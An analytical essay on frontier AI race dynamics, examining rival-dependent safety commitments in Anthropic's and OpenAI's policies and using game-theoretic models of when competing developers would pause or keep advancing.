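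Even a careful leader's judgement that a model is safe may not apply to a follower, because safety depends on the organisation that runs the model as well as the model itself. A might have spent years preparing safeguards for a model at 110, with a large security team and close monitoring of customers. B can match A's capability without having any of these safeguards.

B might reply that A's experience provides evidence. If A's model has been in use for half a year without an accident, B has learned something that A didn't know at release, but not much. Suppose B initially thought the chance of an accident in half a year was equally likely to be 2% or 20%. After half a year without an accident, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises only from 50% to 55%, because a model with a 20% risk would also get through that period without one four times out of five. A long and well-monitored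 record would be more useful, but a follower that waited for one would no longer be following closely.

A follower can go back to using its own judgement by adding the stopping point borrowed from Hooker and setting it at the level where its safeguards are no longer adequate.

### Who leads if cautious developers refuse

If only cautious developers adopt the match-only rule, the others will lead, and new dangers will tend to appear first inside the companies that care least about them. In the earlier five-developer example, A's refusal to lead would slow the frontier only slightly and make B the first to handle every new capability. The slight slowdown might not justify this if A is much more careful than B. If the careful company is E, the slowest, its refusal doesn't change who handles new capabilities first.

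Glover discussed a principle from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, in which Solzhenitsyn said that a lie might come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. A developer that refuses to lead similarly accepts that the frontier may advance, but not through its own work. Glover admired people who act this way but distrusted the principle, because a person may avoid doing wrong while others suffer as a result. His criticism applies to the match-only rule if a cautious leader would make the world safer than a cautious follower.

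Amodei thinks leading does have this kind of benefit. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competitive pressure then makes others adopt them. His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

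He thinks the strategy works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward "with more force", but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that, contrary to a common assumption, the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger Zvi from the debate over Claude 3, emphasizes that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can race to the top, which leads other companies to join both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", and because a company can also race to the top from second or joint first place. He likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at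 Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about the practice's importance.

The two men agree that a follower has some influence and that leading speeds up the field. They disagree about whether the extra influence from being first is worth the extra speed, and neither has measured it. Amodei's recruiting story doesn't settle the question, because it covers the whole period since Anthropic's founding, including years when its public models were clearly behind OpenAI's, and if the method worked in those years, it worked without Anthropic being in the lead. He also runs a company that profits from leading, which is a reason to want better evidence than his impression.

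A rough calculation shows how much extra influence a leader would need. Suppose that in a given period five developers go through five generations of models if the cautious one stays in second place, and six if it leads. With a 2% chance of an accident per model, the total risk over five generations is about 40%, as before. For six generations to be no riskier than five, leading would have to cut the risk at each of the four rivals by about a fifth, beyond any reduction the cautious developer could achieve from second place. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores that the sixth generation is probably more dangerous than the fifth. A cut of a fifth may be achievable, especially if rivals' safeguards are poor and easy to improve. But a developer that leads in order to have influence should be able to name practices that its rivals wouldn't have adopted if it had been level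 with them.

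## Company policies that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's safety policy once had a stopping point based on the company's own safeguards, much like the one suggested above for followers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original commitment as a promise to pause if adequate measures weren't ready before the next level of capability. Version 1.0 made an exception for extreme emergencies, and a footnote in versions 2.0 to 2.2 said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

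That footnote was a rival-dependent clause, one that makes a company's restraint depend on what competitors do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026, depends much more on competitors' actions. OpenAI adopted a rival-dependent clause in 2025. Like the match-only rule, such clauses can have surprising results if every developer adopts them.

### What Anthropic promises when it leads

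Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The wording discussed here comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The appendix covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
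| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

No row requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards or when Anthropic can't tell how good a rival's safeguards are. This gap is large because it includes the situation people worried about an AI race usually have in mind.

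A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also does so if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because AI systems are doing the research, and further acceleration is likely.

Anthropic may already be close to the situation in the first row. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The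 day before, it had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet it.

Even so, the promise to delay probably doesn't apply, because Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement that month. The two companies' thresholds differ, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could be confident that OpenAI was far behind.

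### Three developers two months apart

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted the promise in the first row, and none of them could show that its next model would be safe. Call them A, B and C in order of capability, each two months ahead of the next. Anthropic gives no figure for a significant lead, so this example uses six months.

Under Anthropic's promise, A, B and C may all continue at full speed, even if each of them thinks the next generation is dangerous. The promise restrains a developer only for being *far* ahead, and A, the leader, is only two months ahead of B. Under the match-only rule, A would have to wait while B and C caught up, and then all three would stop.

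If A's lead over its nearest rival is $L$ months and a significant lead is $S$ months, the longest delay the promise can require is

$$\max(0,\ L - S)$$

This assumes that B keeps working at a steady speed, so it closes the gap by one month for every month A waits. A would have to wait at most two months if it had an eight-month lead, and not at all if it had a two-month lead.

A faster developer could eventually build a significant lead, but this may take a long time. In the earlier example, A and B start from the same level, and A gains 15 points a year while B gains 14. After $t$ years A has gained $15t$ points, which B needs $15t/14$ years to gain, so A's lead is $t/14$ years. The lead reaches six months only after seven years, when A is at 205 points. A passes the supposedly dangerous level of 160 after four years, with a lead of about three and a half months.

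From the seventh year, A would have to slow to B's speed, so the frontier would rise by 14 points a year instead of 15. Therefore, if every developer adopts the rule, it limits the gap between first and second place without limiting how far both can advance.

A two-month gap is realistic. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on Epoch AI's index, which is a little under two months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Unreleased models might be further apart, but if A is eight months ahead and can't see what B has built internally, it may lack the "clear evidence" that the promise requires. Uncertainty about rivals therefore tends to remove the duty to delay. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies and will then have to use its judgement.

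Some press coverage made the new policy sound closer to the match-only rule than it is. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. That rule would have let Anthropic match a rival but not overtake it. Version 3.4 doesn't require a rival to have released anything, and Anthropic can be in first place and still have no duty to delay. Both the rule as reported and version 3.4 differ from the policy that Anthropic's chief executive reportedly described in 2022, which limited what the company released.

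### Anthropic's argument and its critics

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to society depends on all developers, not just one. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the least careful companies would "set the pace", while more careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

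In the example of three developers, this argument is strong if B and C are less careful than A. If A stops for four months, B overtakes it after two and C draws level after four, so new dangers will then appear first at less careful companies.

But A's stopping doesn't make the frontier advance any faster, so "set the pace" is slightly misleading. B reaches each new level two months later than A would have, and A has two months to improve its safeguards before anyone overtakes it. Nothing in Anthropic's argument counts against a two-month delay, but a promise that starts at six months doesn't require one.

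Anthropic's policy lists the safeguards that the company thinks the whole industry needs, but the company declines to promise to meet that standard alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic should meet the standard at least while it is ahead of its rivals. He agrees with another commentator, Peter Wildeford, that if it doesn't, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

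His standard amounts to setting $S$ at zero, so A would have to wait up to two months in the three-developer example. If all five developers from the earlier example adopted his standard, the frontier would rise at about 14 points a year from the start, because A could never pull away from B. The frontier would still be far from frozen, because when several developers are level, nobody is in front and any of them may take the next step, a step the match-only rule forbids.

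The critics' other main objection is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly. But he thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, making future coordination harder among AI companies and between them and governments. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

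Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin complained, among other things, that version 3 gave up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei responded by listing costly choices Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These choices are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for its principles, but weaker evidence about what it would do if that were much more expensive.

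In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when its policy doesn't require it. Late that year it postponed early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But every company is already free to pause. A commitment matters to other developers because it lets them know what a company will do when pausing would hurt it.

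The older promise would have worked much better if every developer had adopted it. Each would have stopped where its own safeguards became inadequate, so the frontier would have risen only as fast as the best-protected developer could improve its safeguards. The gap between second and third place would have been irrelevant, and the exception in the footnote would never have applied, because no developer would have gone ahead without adequate safeguards. Anthropic objects that the other developers never made or kept such a promise. That explains why a company might not want to stop alone, but a good replacement would still require everyone to stop if everyone adopted it, and the promise about significant leads doesn't.

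### OpenAI's permission to lower safeguards

OpenAI's clause concerns the quality of safeguards, not the timing of development. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most severe risks from its models, in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause drew criticism at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. It came with four conditions:

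- OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

In its announcement, OpenAI does not say what its safeguards would stay more protective than, but it presumably means those of the rival that prompted the change.

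It is unclear whether the clause is still in force. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It wrote then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but it could have kept that framework and dropped the clause. The clause is therefore firm evidence only of OpenAI's position in April 2025.

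### How far safeguards could fall

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have safeguards that score 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. Each adopts a simple version of OpenAI's clause that lets it lower its safeguards as long as it stays at least half a point above its lowest-scoring rival. A and B may then drop to 3.5, because C scores 3. C can't use the clause, because neither of its rivals scores lower.

The fall stops there because the developer with the weakest safeguards can't cite a rival with weaker ones, and every other developer has to stay above it. The clause can therefore never reduce the lowest score. If the clause didn't require developers to remain more protective, and instead let each go half a point below its least protected rival, A might fall to 2.5, C to 2 and B to 1.5, and they could continue until they had no safeguards left.

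So the condition prevents a race to the bottom, but it keeps A and B only just above the bottom. It also gives C a lot of influence over them. If C lets its safeguards slip to 2 for its own reasons, A and B may fall to 2.5.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent the fall in scores, depending on the type of harm. Suppose a score of 8 means a 2% chance of a serious accident, a score of 7 means 3%, and so on. If accidents at different companies are independent, the chance of at least one is 11.6% at the original scores and 18.7% after A and B have lowered theirs. A's change alone adds about 4 percentage points, which A would have to call a meaningful increase if it assessed the risk honestly.

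Misuse can be different, because criminals who can choose freely among the three models will probably choose C's. Suppose the chance of a serious attack, on the same scale, therefore depends only on the weakest safeguards. A and B can then lower their safeguards to C's level without increasing the overall risk, and the clause permits it. Their weaker safeguards add to the risk only when C improves its own.

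| | A | B | C | Chance of a serious attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 7 | 3 | 7% |
| A and B use the clause | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 7% |
| C then improves to 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 6.5% |
| C improves, but A and B never used the clause | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3% |

If A and B had kept their original safeguards, C's improvement would have reduced the risk by 4 points. Because they didn't, it reduces the risk by only half a point, and C has less reason to improve. The condition that A and B stay more protective than C doesn't require them to return to 8 and 7. They might decide to go back, but rebuilding safeguards costs money, and each could point out that the other hadn't done it yet. An expiry date would help, because a developer that lowered its safeguards because of C would have to restore them within, say, three months of C's improvement.

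Anthropic's policy also covers what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major part of the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. The policy commits Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small.

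These requirements are useful, but they don't solve the problem of every developer making the same argument. In the earlier example of five developers whose models share one flaw, the chance of an accident is 2% whether one of them deploys or all five do. Each could truthfully report that its own model adds no risk beyond what the other four already create. No single company can prevent the risk from the other four, but all five together could.

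### A clause that can raise safeguards

Anthropic's promise for the case where its competitors have strong safeguards works in the other direction. Suppose A, B and C have their original scores of 8, 7 and 3, all three have highly capable models, and a score of 7 is enough to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all three adopt the promise, it doesn't bind A or B, because their competitor C lacks strong safeguards. But C's competitors both have them, so C has to delay until it catches up.

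That is a much better result than the other clauses produce, but it depends on every developer making the promise. If only A and B made it, C's score would stay at 3 and the promise would bind nobody. The developer with the weakest safeguards is probably the least likely to adopt it.

The result also depends on there being only one such developer. If a fourth developer, D, also has a score of 3, C and D can each point to the other, so neither has to delay. C also doesn't have to delay if A and B have already used a clause like OpenAI's to fall to 3.5, because it then has no well-protected competitors to catch up with.

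## Whether developers who wait for one another would stop

A freeze under the match-only rule could also break down because developers watch one another. Each will sometimes wonder whether it would do better by advancing, and whether its rivals are wondering the same thing. How long the freeze lasts depends largely on whether a developer wants to advance when it expects the others to hold back.

### Two games that look alike

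Suppose developers A and B are level, and each can either hold back or advance. If both hold back, each earns 10. If only one advances, it earns 15 and the other earns 5, because customers switch. If both advance, each earns 11, because both have better products. But any advance might cause a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing, and this is equally likely whether one developer advances or both do.

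With a 20% chance of disaster, the expected earnings are as follows (A's come first in each cell).

| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A advances** | 12, 4 | 8.8, 8.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A earns more by advancing whether B holds back (12 instead of 10) or advances (8.8 instead of 4). The same is true for B, so both advance and earn 8.8, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back.

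With a 40% chance of disaster, the same story produces a different game.

| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 3, 9 |
| **A advances** | 9, 3 | 6.6, 6.6 |

A still wants to advance if B does, because the danger exists anyway and A would only lose customers by staying behind. But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it has two stable outcomes, one where both developers hold back and one where both advance. Here A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 78% chance that B will. If the chance of disaster were 60%, that threshold would fall to 38%, because advancing would be worth so little.

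In this example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes one in three. When that chance is below about 9%, neither game applies, because both developers earn more when both advance than when both hold back. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes a similar zone, called Deadlock, where the probability of doom is very low and the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing.

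Axios called the AI companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", on the grounds that everyone might be safer if all slowed down together but a lab that slowed alone would risk defeat. Both statements are true in both tables, so they don't show which game the companies are playing. That depends on whether a developer would stop or carry on alone if its rivals had already stopped.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. On a different panel, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Amodei answered, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." These are the best-known public remarks on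 the subject, but they don't answer whether developers who wait for one another would stop.

So both men prefer a world where everyone slows down to one where everyone races, but so do the players in a prisoner's dilemma, and they race anyway. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to get. This slightly favours the prisoner's dilemma, because players in an assurance game need to know what the others are doing but don't have to be forced to cooperate. Anthropic said that June that it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. That is closer to an assurance game, though Anthropic was predicting its own behaviour in a situation it has never faced.

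### A comparison with tit-for-tat

Even players in a prisoner's dilemma may cooperate if they meet repeatedly. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described two tournaments in which computer programs played the game repeatedly against each other. One of the simplest entries, tit-for-tat, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was never the first to defect, retaliated promptly, forgave quickly and was easy for opponents to understand.

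The match-only rule looks a lot like tit-for-tat. A developer following it starts with restraint and matches any advance another developer makes. If developer A breaks the freeze, developer B follows, and A should foresee this.

However, B's reply is a fairly mild punishment. Tit-for-tat retaliation gives the defector a bad round, whereas A loses its lead but keeps its better model when B matches it. In the example, if no disaster happens, A earns 15 while it is ahead and 11 after B catches up, compared with 10 if it had never moved. The risk of disaster might deter A, but B's reply has little to do with that. If A found the risk acceptable once, it may well find the next step acceptable too.

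Mistakes also have different consequences under tit-for-tat and the matching rule. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating when player A defects by accident. Similarly, suppose developer A tries to match the frontier at 100 points but overshoots to 103.

| Round | Tit-for-tat: A | Tit-for-tat: B | Match-only: A | Match-only: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 100 | 100 |
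| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 103 by mistake | 100 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 103 | 103 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 103 | 103 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 103 | 103 |

The match-only rule handles mistakes better than tit-for-tat in one respect. The tit-for-tat players keep punishing each other for the previous punishment, whereas B's move to 103 only catches up with A and leaves A no lead to match.

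But the tit-for-tat players can repair the damage completely. If B lets the accident pass, both are cooperating again in round 3 and their future earnings are unaffected. Among AI developers, B could also forgive A by staying at 100. That could prevent further increases, but the frontier would still be at 103. Even if A switched its model off, its rivals would have learned that 103 is reachable, and some of them might have matched it already. Developers who want a freeze to last therefore have to put much more effort into avoiding mistakes than tit-for-tat players do, for example by aiming below the frontier.

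### "I will hold back if you will"

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people serve their own interests by being willing to cooperate conditionally. A "straightforward maximizer" takes whatever advantage each situation offers. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people it expects to cooperate in return. In the first table above, two straightforward maximizers would get 8.8 each, and two constrained maximizers could get 10 each if both could tell reasonably well which kind the other was.

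A difficulty arises when two conditional cooperators meet. A will hold back if and only if B does, and B will hold back if and only if A does. Let $a$ be 1 if A holds back and 0 if it advances, and let $b$ be the same for B. Their promises amount to

$$a = b, \qquad b = a$$

If two developers each promise to do only what the other does, they can keep their promises either by both holding back or by both advancing. Even someone who knew everything about their promises couldn't predict which they would do.

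Peter Danielson, another philosopher, wrote players of this kind as computer programs in *Artificial Morality* (1992). Because of the circularity, neither program ever finishes if each has to work out the other's move before choosing its own. A program can avoid this by cooperating with any player whose code is identical to its own, since comparing two texts doesn't require a prediction. Two developers could publish the same commitment in the same words, but outsiders can learn much less about a company from its published commitment than about a program from its code.

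Danielson also described the reciprocal cooperator, a player that cooperates only when it must to get the other player's cooperation. It takes advantage of anyone who cooperates unconditionally, so a rival like that could easily exploit a developer that promised never to advance, whatever happened. The match-only rule offers some protection because the promise ends when the rival advances, although matching is a mild response.

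With five developers, suppose each will hold back only if all four of the others do:

$$a_i = \min_{j \ne i} a_j$$

If five developers each promise to stop once all the others have stopped, the only consistent outcomes are that they all stop or all continue. If one refuses to stop whatever the others do, all five continue. If one stops unconditionally, though, the other four can keep waiting for one another without breaking their promises. Four would have to stop unconditionally before the fifth was bound to stop too. With only two developers, one unconditional stop is enough, so two-player examples can make a unilateral pause look more powerful than it would be with more developers.

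Under a looser condition, in which each developer is willing to hold back once at least one other has, A's decision would be enough to stop everyone. The disagreement over whether a pause by one company would spread may mainly be about which condition is closer to the truth.

### Where the developers start

When a policy is consistent with two outcomes, the starting point can decide between them. Two groups of developers could both honestly describe their policy as doing what the others do and still behave differently. Developers who will move only after someone else does stay still if nobody has moved, while developers who will stop only after someone else does keep going if nobody has stopped.

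Under the match-only rule, developers advance only after another developer has. The executives at Davos were talking about stopping, and their companies were already moving at full speed. Every leading developer could sincerely want a joint slowdown, but none would happen if each waited for the others to slow down first.

A developer that adopted the rule would no longer be waiting for its rivals to stop, because the rule applies whether or not they are still advancing. If all developers adopted it on the same day, the frontier would stop advancing, even if they had all been racing the day before. But a developer that says it will adopt the rule once its rivals have done so is again waiting for them to stop first.

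### How far two racing firms go

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, work out in detail what firms do when each would like to stop if the other did. They are economists at MIT and Columbia, and the version described here dates from August 2026. They open with the remarks from Davos, although they present Amodei as agreeing about a pause when he was answering the comment about a slower pace. Their model makes these assumptions:

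- Two firms start level and advance at the same constant speed. Each decides when to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart.
- A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. After stopping, it goes on earning from what it has built, though a rival that continues can eat into those profits.
- Disaster can strike at any moment while at least one firm is still developing, and it ends both firms' profits forever. The risk never falls as the frontier advances.
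- The risk depends only on the frontier. A second firm close behind the leader adds nothing to it, and the risk disappears when both firms have stopped.

The last assumption fits a hidden threshold that the leader might cross but that is harmless to anyone who stops short of it. It fits theft and misuse much less well.

Let $\lambda(t)$ be the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes when the frontier is at $t$. Let $m(x, y)$ be the percentage rate at which a firm's profit grows as it advances, when its own technology is at $x$ and its rival's is at $y$. If the rival has stopped, advancing a little further raises all the firm's future profits at the rate $m$ but puts all of them at risk at the rate $\lambda$, so the firm continues as long as $m$ exceeds $\lambda$.

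This comparison makes the first point at which $m(t,t) \le \lambda(t)$ an upper bound on the frontier. Suppose both firms have reached that point and can see each other perfectly. If one stops, the other notices and has no reason to continue alone, so either firm can end the race by stopping. Going further wouldn't be worthwhile even if the rival stood still, and it is less worthwhile if the rival keeps going, so neither firm passes this point.

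The lower bound is the first point at which $m(t,0) \le \lambda(t)$, which is where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the start. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to advance, so the last firm to stop goes at least this far.

One of their examples makes the bounds concrete. Each firm competes for a prize that grows at the rate $\beta$ as its own technology improves. The share it wins depends on which firm is ahead, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly. The hazard starts at $\lambda_0$ and grows at the rate $\kappa$, so $\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 e^{\kappa t}$. When the firms are level, each has half the market and can increase its share at the rate $\gamma/2$ by moving ahead, so $m(t,t) = \beta + \gamma/2$. The upper bound is then

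$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\beta + \gamma/2}{\lambda_0}$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, $\gamma = 1$, $\kappa = 0.4$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.2$, this is $2.5 \times \ln 4$, or about 3.5. The lower bound solves

$$\beta + \frac{\gamma}{e^{\gamma t} + 1} = \lambda_0 e^{\kappa t}$$

and comes to about 1.9, where both sides equal roughly 0.43. The unit is the progress a firm makes in one unit of time, which one might think of as a year.

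Fudenberg and Koh also compute an equilibrium in which one firm chooses its stopping point knowing how the other will respond. With these numbers, both firms continue to the upper bound and stop there. If the market were much more sensitive to who is ahead ($\gamma$ above about 1.8), one firm would stop first and the other would go on for a while. The firms never stop together below the upper bound in any equilibrium, because each would prefer to go a bit further if the other stopped.

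The firms do stop, but very late. Adding up the hazard from 0 to 3.5 gives 1.5, so the chance of a disaster along the way is $1 - e^{-1.5}$, or about 78%. Even at the lower bound, it would be about 44%. These parameters only illustrate the formula and are not estimates for AI, but the example shows that a finite stopping point can still be unsafe.

Much of the danger comes from rivalry. At the upper bound, advancing raises each firm's profits by 80% a year. Of that, 30 points come from a better product and 50 from taking the rival's customers. When both firms advance, their market shares don't change, so they gain only the 30%. Two firms that decided jointly would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, at a frontier of about 1.0 and with a 22% chance of disaster.

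As the frontier advances, the firms therefore play all three of the games from the payoff tables. Up to about 1.0, both are glad to advance together. Between 1.0 and 3.5 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would gain from a joint stop but each would carry on if the other stopped. From 3.5 they are in an assurance game. If they adopted the match-only rule at 2.0, both would benefit from the freeze, but each would still be tempted to break it. A freeze at 3.5 wouldn't need much enforcement, but in this example the firms would probably not survive long enough to reach that level.

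### When news of a stop arrives late

In the model so far, each firm notices immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm finds out only after a random delay. Detection occurs at rate $\omega$, so the average delay is $1/\omega$.

A firm that stops first does badly while it waits for its rival to notice. Its technology stands still, it keeps losing customers to its rival, and disaster can still happen because the rival is still advancing. If detection is slow enough, neither firm wants to stop when the other will keep racing until it detects the stop. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain eventually. Better equilibria, in which the firms stop, still exist, but nothing guarantees that the firms will end up in one.

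How slow is too slow depends on the danger. In a simpler example with a constant hazard $\lambda$, a firm's profits grow at the rate $a$ with its own progress and shrink at the rate $b$ with its rival's, and the firm discounts future profits at the rate $r$. Racing forever is self-enforcing when the detection rate is below

$$\bar\omega = \frac{ra}{\lambda - a + b}$$

With $r = 0.1$, $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is 1/15, which is an average delay of 15 years. The threshold is this lenient because a hazard of 1 means that a disaster would arrive after one more year of development on average, which gives the firms an overwhelming reason to stop. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable delay would fall to seven years.

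If detection is fast enough, and profits and risks meet certain conditions far beyond the upper bound, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They still go past the bound because they are in a war of attrition. Both want the race to end, but each would rather keep advancing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

Fortunately, neither firm will hold out for long. Outlasting the rival brings extra profit only until the rival's stop comes to light, so the gain shrinks in proportion to the average delay. Meanwhile, continuing together costs both firms a roughly constant amount per unit of time, so a small gain doesn't justify holding out for long. The expected overshoot beyond the upper bound is therefore at most of order $1/\omega$. Once detection is fast, halving the average delay roughly halves this limit. As the delay approaches zero, the frontier returns to the level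 that firms with perfect information would reach.

### When a firm doubts its rival

Everything above assumes that each firm knows the other is rational and would stop if it made sense to. Fudenberg and Koh then consider a rival that will never stop. They call such a rival a "crazy type", but a sane company that thinks the danger is imaginary would behave the same way.

They return to the constant hazard, set at a level where two rational firms would both want to stop at once if each were sure the other was rational. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. With the numbers used above and an average detection delay of two years, their formulas give these regions.

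| Probability that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | In every equilibrium, both firms race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or never stop |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, and every equilibrium gives them some chance of stopping |

In the middle region, the firms can stop together on an agreed date, but neither is willing to stop alone. In the top region, a firm may find it worthwhile to stop first and hope the other follows. The chance that two rational firms still race forever is then at most the square of the ratio of the odds at the 17% boundary to the odds each firm gives that the other is rational. If each firm thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational, that limit is about 4%.

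Faster detection doesn't always make firms more likely to stop. It makes stopping first more attractive, since the rival responds sooner, but it also makes it more attractive to cheat on an agreed date by continuing until the other firm is confirmed to have stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is rational. With a two-year detection delay, stopping together is an equilibrium. With a one-year delay, that equilibrium disappears and the firms keep racing until disaster. With a six-month delay, they have at least a 40% chance of stopping if both are in fact rational, because stopping first has become worthwhile.

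These thresholds are low because the assumed hazard is so high. Few people would put the chance that a rival is rational below 17%, but if the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, with the same two-year delay, firms that gave each other less than about a 38% chance of being rational would race forever. A developer also has to be confident that its rivals see the danger the way it does. In the earlier example, halving the initial hazard raises the upper bound from 3.5 to 5.2, so a developer that thought the risk was half as large might want to continue well past the point where its more worried rival would stop.

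### What two firms that cannot restart leave out

The upper bound under perfect information also holds with more than two firms. Each firm knows that if it stopped, the others would see this and stop one after another. But trust is harder to establish in a larger group. If a developer has four rivals and gives each an independent 80% chance of stopping when the others do, the chance that all four would stop is 41%.

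*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models any number of labs, and also finds that competition for prizes adds more to the incentive to race as the number of rivals grows, other things being equal. In its calibrated example, the probability of catastrophe is 33% if labs compete for prizes but take full account of the danger to one another, and 12% if they ignore that danger but don't compete for prizes. This suggests that removing the rewards for being ahead would reduce the risk more than making labs care about each other's losses.

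The assumptions about risk matter even more. In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the risk rise with the number of firms still developing, and they find a similar upper bound. They also consider a risk that persists after everyone stops, because the dangerous technology still exists. Firms then compare the growth of their profits with $\lambda'(t)/(r + \lambda(t))$, where $\lambda'(t)$ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the worked example, this ratio never exceeds $\kappa = 0.4$, while profits grow at 0.8. The upper bound of 3.5 therefore disappears and no finite bound replaces it, because a firm gains much less from stopping if stopping doesn't make it safe. For dangers that come from having powerful models around, and not only from building new ones, the model gives little reason to expect that rivals would stop at all.

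The ban on restarting is the biggest difference from the match-only rule. Fudenberg and Koh justify it by noting that a firm might lose the teams and infrastructure it needs to resume. But a developer that follows the match-only rule may resume as soon as somebody passes it. It therefore loses much less by stopping first, because it falls behind only for as long as it takes to catch up. Its stop is also less convincing, since rivals know it may not last.

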